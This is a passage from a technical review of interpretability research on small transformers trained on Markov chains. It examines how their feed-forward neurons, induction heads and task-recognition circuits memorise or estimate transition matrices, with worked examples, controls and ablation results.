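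The order was reversed in Park and colleagues' networks with 128 chains, where memorisation came later. The likely reason is that all of Bietti and colleagues' sequences share one global table, so the network can select the right row from the current token alone, without identifying which of many chains produced the sequence. If so, whether memorisation comes first depends on how much the network has to identify before it can look up an answer.

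Later in training, the probe scores of the feed-forward matrix and the second attention layer's output matrix both got slightly worse. Bietti and colleagues describe this as a tension between the two matrices. Both add to the same logits, and the feed-forward layer's input now includes the induction head's output. The feed-forward layer can use that output to detect whether the current token is a trigger in this sequence, and if it does, its matrix no longer has to match the global table.

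When the triggers vary, learning the task also moves the layer's output away from the global table. If a character is a trigger in a tenth of the sequences and its output characters are uniformly random, the best prediction from that character alone is roughly 0.9 times its row in the global table plus 0.1 times the uniform distribution. A network's predictions could therefore improve while its divergence from the global table increased, so a rising divergence does not by itself mean that the network is forgetting.

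### From a matrix to an MLP

The linear layer has no neurons, but Wang and Sato show how an MLP could hold the same table with one neuron per token. The input weights of token i's neuron are that token's embedding, and the neuron's output weights are Σⱼ ln T(i, j) · u(j), the logits of the token's row written in terms of the output embeddings. If the embeddings are orthogonal, token X activates only its own neuron, and the layer outputs the row for X. This is a simple case of the key-value picture of Geva and colleagues, with a complete transition row in every value.

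The nonlinearity can also reduce interference. Bietti and colleagues note that if each neuron subtracts a threshold before applying the nonlinearity, small accidental overlaps produce no activation. This lets an MLP store more than a linear layer, but requires more computation.

Both arguments concern weights chosen by hand. Bietti and colleagues checked trained networks by repeating their experiment with normalisation, trainable embeddings and an MLP as the second feed-forward layer. The probe scores developed much as before, so the method does not depend on that layer being linear. However, the probe tests only the layer as a whole, so a low divergence does not show that a trained network has Wang and Sato's arrangement of one neuron per row.

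The MLP also makes the probe harder to interpret. In the full network, a feed-forward layer receives the whole residual stream, not just the token's embedding. A linear layer's output is the sum of its responses to each part of the stream, so its response to the embedding alone is exactly what the embedding contributes. In an MLP, the other parts can switch neurons on or off, so the layer may behave differently in a real sequence than in the probe.

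### Does the network use the table?

Even a perfect match would not determine the network's prediction, because other components contribute to the logits. Wang and Sato calculate this for a network built by hand, with strong attention to earlier occurrences of the current token. The logit for token j is then approximately

ln T(i, j) + τ · s(j),

where s(j) is the share of earlier occurrences of i that j followed, and τ is the strength of the induction head. Suppose the stored row for X is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), but Z has followed X every time in the present sequence. With τ = 3, the network predicts about (0.02, 0.15, 0.83), although the divergence of its feed-forward layer from the stored row is exactly zero.

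Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, combined a similar probe with an ablation. They changed the task so that the sequence's output character followed a fixed trigger only half the time. Otherwise, the next token was a "noise" token that was the same in all sequences. The network could learn a single link between trigger and noise that held for every sequence, but had to find each sequence's output character in the context.

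Chen and colleagues passed the trigger's embedding through the second MLP block and the unembedding, and compared the noise token's logit with the highest logit of any other token. The noise token's logit became the highest early in training, before the network had learned to predict the correct output character. The full network later gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When they removed the second MLP block, the network gave the correct character a probability of about 0.98.

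The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. The probe shows that the block favours the noise token when it receives the trigger, and the ablation shows that the full network depends on the block to predict that token. This evidence is still narrower than a match to a whole transition table, because it covers one transition and measures a difference between logits instead of a full distribution.

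Chen and colleagues also found that in a network without feed-forward layers, the second attention layer's value matrix stored this link instead. Bietti and colleagues warn that in networks with several layers and attention heads, the same mechanism can appear in different places from one training run to the next. A high divergence in one layer therefore does not show that the network has failed to learn the table.

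Replacing a layer's weights can provide another test. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a version for a network trained on one set of sequences and then another. If the MLP holds the associations for the first set, putting back its earlier weights should restore recall of those sequences, even with the later attention weights. If the attention weights hold them, using the later attention weights should eliminate that recall. Unlike the probe, this tests the associations inside a working network.

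### From layers to neurons

A layer can match a row exactly even if none of its neurons does. Suppose one neuron's contribution equals the logits for (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Replacing it with two neurons that have the same input weights and half the output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. But each new neuron on its own gives about (0.20, 0.52, 0.28), which is 0.076 nats away from the row. Neurons can also split a row so that none of them resembles it, with some raising the logit for Y and others lowering the logit for X.

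The probe also assumes that the current token determines the correct row of transition probabilities. In Park and colleagues' task, the correct row also depends on the chain, which the state's embedding does not encode. Feeding only that embedding through the layer would give one distribution, with no single row to compare it with. A researcher can either add information about the chain to the layer's input or compare each neuron's output weights with all the stored rows.

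## Matching single neurons to single rows of a transition matrix

Park and colleagues tried to rebuild whole transition matrices using a single neuron for each row. They report that this works for training matrices when a network memorises, but not when it relies on bigram generalisation. If so, researchers can see in the weights whether a network has memorised, rather than only inferring it from tests on predictions. The strength of this evidence depends on how Park and colleagues turn a neuron into a distribution and on how well neurons match rows by chance.

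### The search, step by step

The search needs a trained network and a list of target rows. With K chains of C states, there are K × C targets. The full procedure is:

1. Take one neuron's output weights and multiply them by its activation.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix and apply softmax to get the neuron's direct output distribution.
3. Compute the KL divergence between this distribution and every target row.
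4. Keep the row with the lowest divergence as the neuron's match.
5. Repeat these steps for every neuron in the block.
6. Ablate each matched neuron and measure how much the network's predictions change, both where the matched row applies and where it does not.

For output weights v, activation a and unembedding matrix U, and leaving normalisation aside for now, the first two steps give

p = softmax(a · U v).

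A researcher can also go through the rows and pick the best-matching neuron for each. Every row then gets a neuron, whereas starting from the neurons leaves some rows without a match. However, some of the matches may be poor, and the same neuron can stand for several rows. Park and colleagues start from the rows, which gives them a complete matrix.

### A worked example

Suppose a target row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a neuron matches this row exactly if its first logit exceeds the third by ln 7 (about 1.95) and its second exceeds the third by ln 2 (about 0.69). A neuron that writes the logits (2.0, 0.8, 0) comes very close.

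The table shows this neuron at three activations, then two other neurons whose logits add up to (2.0, 0.8, 0). The divergences are KL(target ‖ output), in nats.

| Neuron | Logits | Distribution | Divergence from the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 2.0, 0.8, 0 | 0.696, 0.210, 0.094 | 0.0004 |
| Same neuron, half the activation | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.522, 0.286, 0.192 | 0.07 |
| Same neuron, twice the activation | 4.0, 1.6, 0 | 0.902, 0.082, 0.017 | 0.18 |
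| First neuron of a pair | 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 0.04 |
| Second neuron of a pair | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.237, 0.527, 0.237 | 0.48 |

The single neuron matches the row at only one of the three activations, so a researcher who reads it at the wrong scale might discard it.

When both neurons in the pair fire, they give the same prediction as the single neuron because the network adds their logits. Neither matches the row on its own, and the second scores worse than a uniform distribution, which is 0.30 nats from the row. Removing the second neuron still raises the pair's error from 0.0004 to 0.04. Removing one neuron from a pair leaves the other's distribution, so removing the neuron with the worse score does less damage, but still some.

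The first neuron of the pair could also produce a false match. Its distribution is only 0.0005 nats from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If another chain contains that row, the search will match the neuron to it, and the match will appear very precise even though the network uses the neuron to build a different row.

### Activation and normalisation

The final normalisation also affects a neuron's scale, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole residual stream. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and some versions add a learned constant vector.

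Let σ be this standard deviation, v̄ the neuron's output weights with their mean subtracted, and U′ the unembedding matrix with the learned factors included. The neuron then adds the logits

(a / σ) · U′ v̄.

A neuron's effect depends on its activation relative to the size of the residual stream, so the same activation has less effect when other components write larger vectors.

Park and colleagues instead normalise each neuron's output weights separately, as if that neuron alone made up the stream. They do not report scaling the weights by the activation first, but this would have made no difference, because a positive activation scales the weights and their standard deviation by the same factor, which the normalisation cancels.

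In a working network, a neuron's share of the stream is usually much smaller. Suppose a neuron gives the logits (2.0, 0.8, 0) when normalised by itself, but its contribution to the stream has a tenth of the stream's standard deviation. It adds only (0.2, 0.08, 0) to the real logits. Those logits alone would give probabilities of about (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), which is close to uniform and 0.24 nats from the row. Conversely, a neuron can add the right logits in the working network and still score badly, because normalising it by itself makes its distribution too peaked.

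One remedy is to record a and σ while the network processes sequences from the relevant chain, then use their typical values in the search. Another is to try many scales for each neuron and keep the best one. The second method tests only whether the logits are in the right proportions. It also makes close matches easier to find, so any comparison with chance must try the same scales and keep the best one too.

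In a separate analysis that did use activations, Park and colleagues ranked neurons by their activation on training sequences, added the outputs of the most active ones, weighted by activation, and compared the sum with the correct row. The more chains a network had trained on, the more neurons they had to include to approach the row. They define a neuron's output as its distribution, and if they added these distributions rather than the underlying vectors, the sum differs from what the network computes. For the example pair, averaging the two distributions gives (0.51, 0.32, 0.17), whereas adding the logits gives (0.70, 0.21, 0.09).

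### Why the search covers only the last block

Park and colleagues examine only the neurons in the second MLP block. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow that block, so a direct readout captures a neuron's whole effect on the prediction.

A neuron in the first block also writes to the stream, but the second attention block and the second MLP block then process its output. It might affect the prediction mainly by activating later neurons, which its direct output distribution would not show. Geva and colleagues suggest another reason for the poor agreement they found in the lower layers of their language model. These layers may not represent words in the same way as the output embeddings do, in which case multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives meaningless distributions.

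If a network divides its stored matrices between the two MLP blocks, searching only the last block could find poor matches even when the network has memorised every chain. Gibson and colleagues found that both blocks help to retrieve the matrix during unigram memorisation.

### Reconstructing the training matrices

Park and colleagues ran the search on three fully trained networks. The networks trained on 4 and 64 chains mostly used bigram memorisation, while the one trained on 2,048 chains used bigram generalisation. For each network, they computed the direct output distributions of all 256 neurons in the last MLP block. They then picked a training chain at random and, for each row of its matrix, selected the neuron with the lowest KL divergence. The ten selected distributions form the reconstructed matrix.

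With 4 chains, the reconstructions closely resemble the original matrices. With 64, the most likely transitions are mostly correct, but their probabilities are inaccurate. With 2,048, the reconstructed rows are nearly uniform and show little of the original structure.

The researchers averaged the divergence over 100 randomly chosen rows because they judged that scoring all 20,480 rows of the largest training set would take too much computation. They did the same for rows of matrices the network had never trained on, and for a network with random weights.

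| Network | Divergence from training rows | Divergence from unseen rows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chains | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 64 chains | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 chains | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Untrained | 0.34 | – | – |

All three trained networks, including the one that generalises, do much better than the untrained one. Most of this improvement is not due to memorisation. In the network with 64 chains, the divergence is 0.21 nats lower than in the untrained network on unseen rows, and only another 0.02 lower on training rows. Park and colleagues consider the unseen rows the more meaningful baseline.

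The difference of 0.08 with 4 chains is good evidence that neurons have output weights resembling particular training rows. The 64-chain evidence is much weaker. The published averages have no standard errors, but if the best match varies by about 0.1 nats from row to row, an average over 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.01, so differences of 0.01 and 0.02 could both be noise. The 64-chain network's predictions clearly show that it memorises, so a search for one neuron per row can miss most of what a network has stored.

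Park and colleagues also compared the stationary distribution of each chain with that of its reconstruction, but the resulting figures are hard to interpret. For training chains, they equal the row averages to two decimal places in all three trained networks. The figure for the untrained network is 0.30, although a uniform distribution should be only about 0.05 nats from the stationary distribution of a typical ten-state chain.

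In a second experiment, the researchers tracked the matches through training. At every saved checkpoint, they drew 100 training rows and 100 unseen rows and found the neuron that best matched each one. As a further baseline, they replaced the neurons with 256 random distributions, drawn the same way as the matrix rows.

With 4 chains, the scores for training rows and unseen rows diverged clearly once the network entered the bigram memorisation phase. With 64 chains, this pattern appeared only partly. With 2,048 chains, the neurons ended up further from the training rows than the random distributions were.

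The timing of the matches is stronger evidence for the link to memorisation than the final scores are. Networks trained on different numbers of chains could differ in many ways, but the number of neurons and the readout stay the same within a run. In the 4-chain network, the match to training rows improved as the predictions shifted towards bigram memorisation. The 2,048-chain network shows that long training alone does not produce such matches.

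### Matches by chance

Why do the neurons match unseen rows so well? Part of the answer is that the search keeps the best of 256 candidates.

Suppose a fraction f of arbitrary distributions would count as a match for a given row. If the neurons were independent, the probability that at least one of the 256 neurons matched the row would be 1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁶. If f is 0.1%, this is 23%. A network with 64 chains has 640 rows, so about 145 of them would have a matching neuron even if the network had stored nothing. If f is 1%, the probability for each row rises to 92%.

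The lowest divergence expected by chance also depends on the number of states, C. Close to a row, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, and a row has C − 1 free numbers, so the fraction of distributions within a small divergence ε of the row is proportional to ε raised to the power (C − 1)/2. With three states, doubling the number of neurons roughly halves the lowest divergence expected by chance. With ten states, halving it takes about 23 times as many neurons. Close matches are therefore less likely to arise by chance in the experiments than in the three-state example above.

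The same geometry gives a rough estimate of 0.15 nats for the distance between a given ten-state row and the closest of 256 random distributions. The trained networks score 0.13 to 0.18 on unseen rows, which is about what one would expect from 256 varied distributions unrelated to those rows.

The untrained network does much worse because its neurons are not varied enough. Park and colleagues initialise the unembedding with random weights of standard deviation 0.02. After normalisation, a neuron's output weights form a vector of length 8, so its logits differ by only about 0.16 from one state to another. All 256 distributions are therefore close to uniform, and even the best matches a typical row poorly. Training on almost anything would make them more peaked and more varied, so beating the untrained network shows little beyond the fact that training changed the output weights.

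If the search starts from neurons instead, each neuron's best match is picked from K × C rows, which is 40 rows with 4 chains and 20,480 with 2,048 chains. The comparison therefore needs an equally long list of new rows, as in the test of a network's predictions against fresh random matrices.

### Controls for a neuron match

A low divergence has several possible explanations besides recall, and different controls test different ones.

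| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | Run by Park and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of fresh random matrices | The neurons match any row equally well | Yes |
| Random distributions in place of neurons | Any 256 varied distributions would match as well | Yes |
| Untrained network | The architecture or the readout produces the match | Yes |
| Activations on held-out sequences | The neuron does not fire when the row applies | No |
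| Ablation on the matched row and on others | The network does not use the neuron, or uses it for something else | No |

An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat in this experiment, but it can be hard to beat in others. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models. In these models, a Markov chain moves among hidden states, and the network sees only a symbol that each state emits at random. There were four hidden states and six possible symbols. After training, the study grouped the activations after the last block into four clusters, assigned each cluster to a hidden state, and counted the moves between clusters to estimate the transition matrix.

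When the symbols clearly indicated the hidden states, the estimate's average divergence from the true matrix was 0.114 nats for the trained network and 0.120 for an untrained one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shuffling the cluster labels raised the trained network's divergence to 0.379. When the symbols were less informative, training helped, with a divergence of 0.221 against 0.271 for the untrained network. When they were nearly uninformative, the trained network did no better than shuffled or random labels.

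This problem arises because activations depend on the input. Even random weights pass on information about the symbols, and the symbols reveal the hidden states. Output weights don't depend on the input, so those of an untrained network contain no information about the chains. A neuron search can have the same problem if it uses activations to select neurons or set their scale. An untrained network must then go through the same selection as a control.

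Held-out sequences matter for the same reason. If researchers select a neuron because it was very active on certain sequences, its activation on those sequences tends to overstate how reliably it fires. Abdullah X used 60% of the sequences set aside for analysis to form the clusters and a separate 20% to compute the results. A neuron search could likewise use one set of sequences to select and scale the neurons and another to test when they fire.

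A network with 4 chains has 40 combinations of chain and current state, each with its own row. Such a test could check whether a neuron that matches the row for state 3 in chain 2 is most active when the sequence comes from chain 2 and has just reached state 3. If firing had nothing to do with output weights, about 1 in 40 matched neurons would pass. Park and colleagues select neurons by their output weights alone, so their matches don't show whether any of these neurons fires at the right time.

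Results from Geva and colleagues suggest that this is a real concern. They selected the 100 neurons in their language model whose output weights gave the highest probability to a single word, then examined the 50 training passages that activated each neuron most. For 54 of the 100 neurons, none of the 50 passages continued with the neuron's top word. Among the rest, 92% of the passages for one neuron continued with its top word, "part", but only 4% of those for another continued with its top word, "jail". This test is harsher than the one for Markov chains because natural text can continue in many ways. Even so, strongly peaked output weights are a poor guide to when a neuron fires.

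Ablation is most informative when researchers measure its effect separately for each row. Suppose they ablate the neuron that matches state 3 in chain 2. If the neuron encodes only that row, the error should increase for that row and hardly anywhere else. If the error increases for every state of chain 2, the neuron probably helps to represent the chain. If it increases for state 3 in all chains, the neuron may respond mainly to the current state. Averaging the error over all sequences would hide these differences. It could also make an important neuron look irrelevant, because each row applies to only a small share of positions.

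Abdullah X used a comparable check on clusters, replacing the activation at one position with the average activation of a chosen cluster. The target was the distribution of symbols that the corresponding hidden state emits. With informative symbols, the replacement reduced the divergence from this target from 0.785 to 0.323 nats, while inserting the average of a wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. The improvement therefore depends on which cluster's average is inserted.

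A small effect from ablating one neuron is harder to interpret. With 4 chains, the last block has about six neurons for every row, so several may write similar logits, and removing one may change little. Researchers can then ablate together all the neurons that match a row, and compare the effect with that of ablating the same number of equally active neurons that match other rows.

Park and colleagues call their neuron analysis preliminary and suggest causal experiments as future work for their related findings about attention. Gibson and colleagues ran ablations on the same task, but they removed connections between whole blocks, so their results concern the role of the last MLP block as a whole, not of any of its 256 neurons individually.

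## The circuits that recall and the circuits that estimate

To produce a stored row, the last MLP block needs the current state and some indication of which chain generated the sequence. Gibson and colleagues removed connections inside trained networks to trace how this information reaches the block. They also traced the circuit that estimates transitions from the sequence. Both circuits begin by pairing each state with the one before it. They differ in what the second attention layer does with these pairs and in how much the last MLP block has to store.

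### Tracing circuits by removing connections

Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, Gibson and colleagues can treat the network as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the four blocks and the final readout, and each of the 15 edges is a vector that one node passes to a later one.

The researchers then make a more detailed graph, with 23 edges. An attention block scores a pair of positions by comparing a query computed at the position that receives information with a key computed at the position that supplies it. The researchers give queries and keys their own nodes because a block can use one source to decide where to attend and another to decide what to copy. They also split the second attention block's output into three parts, by whether the information came from the embedding, the first attention block or the first MLP block.

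The procedure for each network is:

1. Run the network on 512 sequences and record the vector on every edge.
2. Pick one edge and replace its vector with the average over the 512 sequences.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones.
4. Repeat this for every edge, and keep the edges whose normalised divergence is above 0.25.

The average has a typical size and direction, but it no longer distinguishes one sequence from another. For example, if the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block carries the average, the block receives no information through that edge about whether the current state is X or Y.

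Removing one edge at a time can miss redundant connections. If two edges carry the same information, removing either changes little, so the procedure discards both even though the network needs one of them. To check for this, Gibson and colleagues removed all the discarded edges at once and then tried adding and removing single edges. This changed three of the four circuits, each by one or two edges.

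The table summarises their interpretation. They traced the generalising circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorising circuits in one trained on 32.

| Method | First attention block | First MLP block | Second attention block | Second MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram generalisation | Averages the states | Turns the average into logits | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unigram memorisation | Averages the states | Combines the average with the current state | Passes some of this to the readout | Helps to retrieve the row |
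| Bigram generalisation | Copies the previous state | Re-encodes each pair | Averages over positions that follow the current state | Turns the average into logits |
| Bigram memorisation | Copies the previous state | Embeds each pair | Averages over all positions | Decodes the row |

### The statistical induction head

The circuit for bigram generalisation is a statistical induction head, which averages over what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, instead of copying what followed one of them. Edelman et al. (2024) introduced the name in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers on sequences each drawn from a new Markov chain, mostly with two or three states, so there was no fixed set of transition matrices to memorise. The models' predictions were close to those of the best possible predictor.

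Edelman and colleagues also show how to build the circuit by hand from two attention layers. Each position's vector has three sections, which hold the current state, the previous state and the output. The table shows the first two sections for the sequence used earlier, after the first attention layer copies each state into the next position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
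| Current state | X | Y | X | Y | Z | X | Y | X |
| Previous state | – | X | Y | X | Y | Z | X | Y |

The network has to predict what follows the X at position 8. The second attention layer compares this X with the previous state stored at every position and finds matches at positions 2, 4 and 7. It averages the current states at those three positions and writes the result into the output section. All three states are Y, so the average has all its weight on Y.

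This average is not yet the best prediction. It contains only shares, not counts, so it would be the same whether X had occurred three times or three hundred, whereas adding one to each count gives Y a probability of only 4/6 after three occurrences. The average must also be converted to logits, which are logarithms, and a linear readout cannot take logarithms. Gibson and colleagues point out that an MLP block after the two attention layers can do this.

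The one difference between the trained network and the hand-built version is that the trained network's queries, keys and averaged vectors come mainly from the first MLP block, not directly from the embedding and the first attention block. The MLP block may be cleaning up the representation of each pair, but the matching and averaging are the same. The hand-built circuit shows that this block is not necessary for estimation, though it is necessary in the memorising circuit.

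Park and colleagues found the same attention patterns in a network with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains. At step 855, during bigram generalisation, the first layer attended almost only to the previous state, and the second layer's attention peaked at the positions where the stored previous state matched the current one. By step 110,133, during bigram memorisation, the second layer's attention was nearly uniform. These patterns are what we would expect from the two circuits, but the evidence that the network's predictions depend on them comes from the edge ablations, not from the attention maps alone.

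### Why the estimating circuit appears suddenly

The first layer copies the previous state and the second layer looks for matches, but neither step is of much use without the other. To study how training gets past this, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to two attention layers with eight adjustable numbers, plus a preference for each relative distance. After training, only two quantities in the attention layers had moved far from zero: the strength of attention to the previous state (δ) and the strength of matching (β).

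A careful calculation shows that two weak statistical effects push β and δ in the right direction near the start of training. A rougher calculation misses these effects and suggests that the loss improves only with the product of β and δ, in which case training would barely move either while both are close to zero. The effect on δ arises because a random chain with ten states returns to the same state after two steps with an average probability of about 10.8%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. The previous state is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than chance. This effect is unrelated to estimating transitions, but it starts the first layer attending to the previous state. Once β and δ are large enough to reinforce each other, the loss drops sharply.

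The researchers tested this by randomly replacing the second-to-last state of each training sequence, which removes the effect on δ. As they had predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than in proportion to it. Edelman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the dependence between the layers. They also found that networks learned faster on data in which single-state frequencies were useless, which suggests that these frequencies delay the circuit's formation.

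The theory explains the sudden drop better than it explains the drop's timing. It predicts how the time until the drop increases with sequence length, but the prediction fails for rotary position encoding, which the main network uses.

### The task recognition head

The circuit for bigram memorisation also starts by copying the previous state to each position, but its second attention layer does not look for matches. It averages over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues describe three stages, an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

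1. The first attention and MLP blocks turn each neighbouring pair of states into a vector, λ(previous state, current state).
2. The second attention block averages these vectors over the sequence:

   φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

3. The second MLP block combines φ with the current state and outputs the next-state distribution:

   p = ψ(sₙ, φ)

They call φ a task vector, where a "task" means predicting sequences from one chain, and they call the whole circuit a task recognition head. Other research on language models uses both terms differently. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes task vectors as activations taken from prompts with examples of a task. Adding these activations to a run without examples can make a model perform the task. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task recognition head is a single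 attention head.

An average can identify a chain because the likelihood of a sequence is a product of transition probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. For the two chains in the first example, the vector for each pair could be a single number, the logarithm of the ratio of the pair's probability under the first chain to its probability under the sticky chain. This number is ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, for X→Y, 0.92 for Y→X, and 0.41 for both Y→Z and Z→X. For X, Y, X, Y, Z, X, Y, X, the average of the seven pairs is 0.91. Multiplying by seven and exponentiating gives about 600, the likelihood ratio calculated earlier. For the same states in the order X, X, Y, Y, X, Z, Y, X, the average is only 0.09 and the ratio is 1.8.

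The embedding of a pair has to be nonlinear, which is why this circuit needs the first MLP block. If λ were the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs in each role. In both sequences above, X, Y and Z occur three, three and one times as the previous state, and the same number of times as the current state. A linear embedding would give the two sequences identical task vectors, although the first clearly favours one chain and the second barely favours either.

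One number is enough to distinguish two chains. With K chains, the same scheme needs K − 1 numbers. The residual stream has only 64, so a network trained on hundreds of chains has to compress the evidence, which limits how reliably it can tell them apart.

### Swapping task vectors

If the decoder identifies the chain only from φ, replacing φ with its value from another chain should make the network predict that other chain's transitions. To test this, Gibson and colleagues ran a network on sequences from one chain and stored the output of the second attention block. They then ran the network on sequences from a second chain, replacing that block's output with the stored vectors.

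Suppose the stored vector comes from a sequence generated by the first chain that ends in Z, and the second run uses a sequence from the sticky chain that ends in X. The three possible sources of information lead to different predictions of X, Y and Z:

| What the prediction would use | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Chain and current state from the second run | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Chain and current state from the stored vector | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
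| Chain from the stored vector, current state from the second run | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |

The actual networks followed the pattern in the last line. Their predictions were close to those of a reference predictor that identifies the chain from one sequence and takes the current state from the other. This is strong evidence that the decoder receives the chain and the current state separately, because the patched network combines them in a way neither original run did. The same experiment worked for unigram memorisation when the researchers overwrote the output of the first attention block, where that circuit averages the states.

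Patching the task vector still worked in networks with 64 or 128 training chains, but the circuit traced with 32 chains did not reproduce these networks' predictions well, and adding single edges to it helped only slightly. Gibson and colleagues conclude that these networks keep the three-stage structure but have additional dependencies between blocks. They associate these dependencies with numbers of chains above the first threshold, but 64 is below their own estimate of that threshold, so the dependencies may simply develop as the number of chains grows.

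### What the task vector encodes

The vector φ could summarise the transitions in the sequence or identify the chain that produced them. Patching cannot distinguish these possibilities, because either kind of vector would carry the other chain's information into the new run. If φ contains the transition frequencies, the decoder can calculate a prediction from φ and the current state without a stored transition matrix, but if φ only identifies the chain, the probabilities have to come from the decoder's weights.

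Gibson and colleagues first estimated how much information φ contains about the chain's identity. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes log₂ K bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training, and plots of the task vectors showed separate clusters forming for different chains.

The figures depend on several approximations. The researchers calculated the information in task vectors from the first MLP block's output for each possible pair of states, rather than measuring it in actual task vectors. They assumed a normal distribution and a sequence of 128 states. They left the network with 64 chains out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, probably as an artefact of the method. The rise in the other networks agrees with the patching results, but its exact level is uncertain.

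φ could carry a lot of information about the chain and still summarise the transitions, so they trained one linear decoder to identify the chain from φ and another to recover the sequence's transition frequencies. They also trained separate models to produce the best possible vector for each task. They then scored each decoder on a scale where 0 means it does as well with φ as with a vector made for its own task, and 1 means it does only as well as with a vector made for the other task.

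The score for transition frequencies was always above 1, so the network's vector was a worse source of them than a vector designed only to identify chains. The score for chain identity was below 1 as long as the network was wide enough for the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues conclude that φ represents the probabilities of the different chains given the sequence.

This is convincing for small numbers of chains. With more chains, neither score was below 1, so the experiment does not show what φ encodes in those cases. A linear decoder can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, which the nonlinear second MLP block might still be able to use.

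### The second threshold

Above the first threshold, a network learns to estimate transitions before it memorises. The second threshold is the number of chains above which memorisation never takes over, however long training lasts. It is hard to measure directly because a network that has not memorised by the end of training might still do so later.

Gibson and colleagues estimated the threshold K₂ in two ways. One was to measure how long each network stayed in the generalising phase before its training loss fell below the lowest value that counting can achieve, which is only possible with some memorisation. Apart from an offset, this time grew in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains, and the best fit for K₂ was about 7,000. According to this formula, the time is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000 as with 1,000.

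The other estimate uses the share of training chains that a network memorises. This share falls steadily once there are more than about 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, so their rough agreement supports a limit in the thousands but not a precise value.

The size of the network makes such a limit plausible. The second MLP block has about 33,000 weights, the same order as the 23,000 or so free numbers in the matrices of 256 chains. The matrices of 7,000 chains contain 630,000, or about seven for every weight in the whole network. Near the second threshold, a network could therefore store only rough versions of most matrices. Memorisation stops helping when these rough versions predict no better than counting.

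### Where the bottleneck is

To find out which part of the circuit sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the task recognition head. It has no attention layers, so the first MLP receives each pair of neighbouring states directly. The model averages this MLP's outputs into a task vector, which the second MLP receives together with the current state. The researchers can choose the length of the task vector freely, whereas in the transformer it is tied to the width of the residual stream.

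Like the transformer, the minimal model beats counting on the training chains when there are few of them but not when there are many. Because the minimal model cannot form an induction head, the number of chains at which it loses this advantage shows the limits of the task vector mechanism alone.

The maximum number of chains the model could memorise was nearly the same whether the encoder (the first MLP) had one hidden layer or two. Removing one of the two hidden layers in the decoder (the second MLP) cut this maximum by about a factor of ten, from thousands of chains to hundreds. The maximum also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100.

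This fits how the circuit divides the computation. The encoder only has to handle 100 possible pairs of states, however many chains the network trains on. The decoder has to produce a different row for every combination of chain and current state, so each additional chain adds 10 rows.

The minimal model is more useful for identifying which part matters than for predicting the size of the limit. With one hidden layer, as in the transformer's second MLP block, the minimal model's limit is in the hundreds, far below the transformer's estimated 5,000 to 7,000. One possible reason is that information about the current state passes through the transformer's first MLP block before it reaches the second, which adds a stage of processing. The researchers also stopped training the minimal model after 400,000 steps. They varied only the depth of the MLPs, so the experiment does not show whether a wider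 decoder would help as much as a deeper one.

### When the recall circuit estimates

The task recognition head can generalise as well as memorise. When Gibson and colleagues trained the minimal model on very many chains with a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, the model predicted new chains about as well as counting does, even though it had no induction head.

The number is 100 because ten states form 10 × 10 pairs, so a vector of that length can hold the frequency of every pair in the sequence. In the three-state example, nine numbers would be enough. The sequence X, Y, X, Y, Z, X, Y, X contains X→Y three times, Y→X twice, and Y→Z and Z→X once each. If the task vector holds these frequencies and the current state is X, the decoder can select the pairs that start with X and scale them to sum to 1. An induction head makes the same estimate, but it uses attention to select the relevant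 transitions before averaging, while this circuit averages all transitions and selects the relevant ones in the decoder.

A shorter vector cannot hold all the frequencies, so averaging loses some of the information the decoder would need for estimation. The vector may still hold enough to distinguish a limited number of chains. On this account, a task recognition head memorises because its vector is compressed and its training data come from a limited set of chains.

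The full transformer behaves the same way. Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to average uniformly, which makes an induction head impossible. Bigram generalisation still appeared once the residual stream had more than about 100 dimensions. The standard network has 64, which explains why it needs an induction head to generalise.

Attention patterns therefore don't reliably distinguish memorisation from generalisation in wider networks. Some of the networks that Park and colleagues trained had vectors of 256 numbers, so uniform attention in their second layer would be compatible with either. Swapping task vectors doesn't settle the question either, because a vector of pair frequencies also carries one chain's transitions into another run. A better test would patch in the vector from a chain outside the training set. A decoder that estimates should then predict with the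 new chain's row, whereas one that has memorised can only produce a row from a stored chain or a blend of several.

### What a single matching neuron could be doing

In the memorising network with 32 chains, the second MLP block supplies the logits, and the traced circuit needs no direct connection from the embedding to the readout. The neurons in this block together write the predicted row, so it is reasonable to search their output weights for matches to rows.

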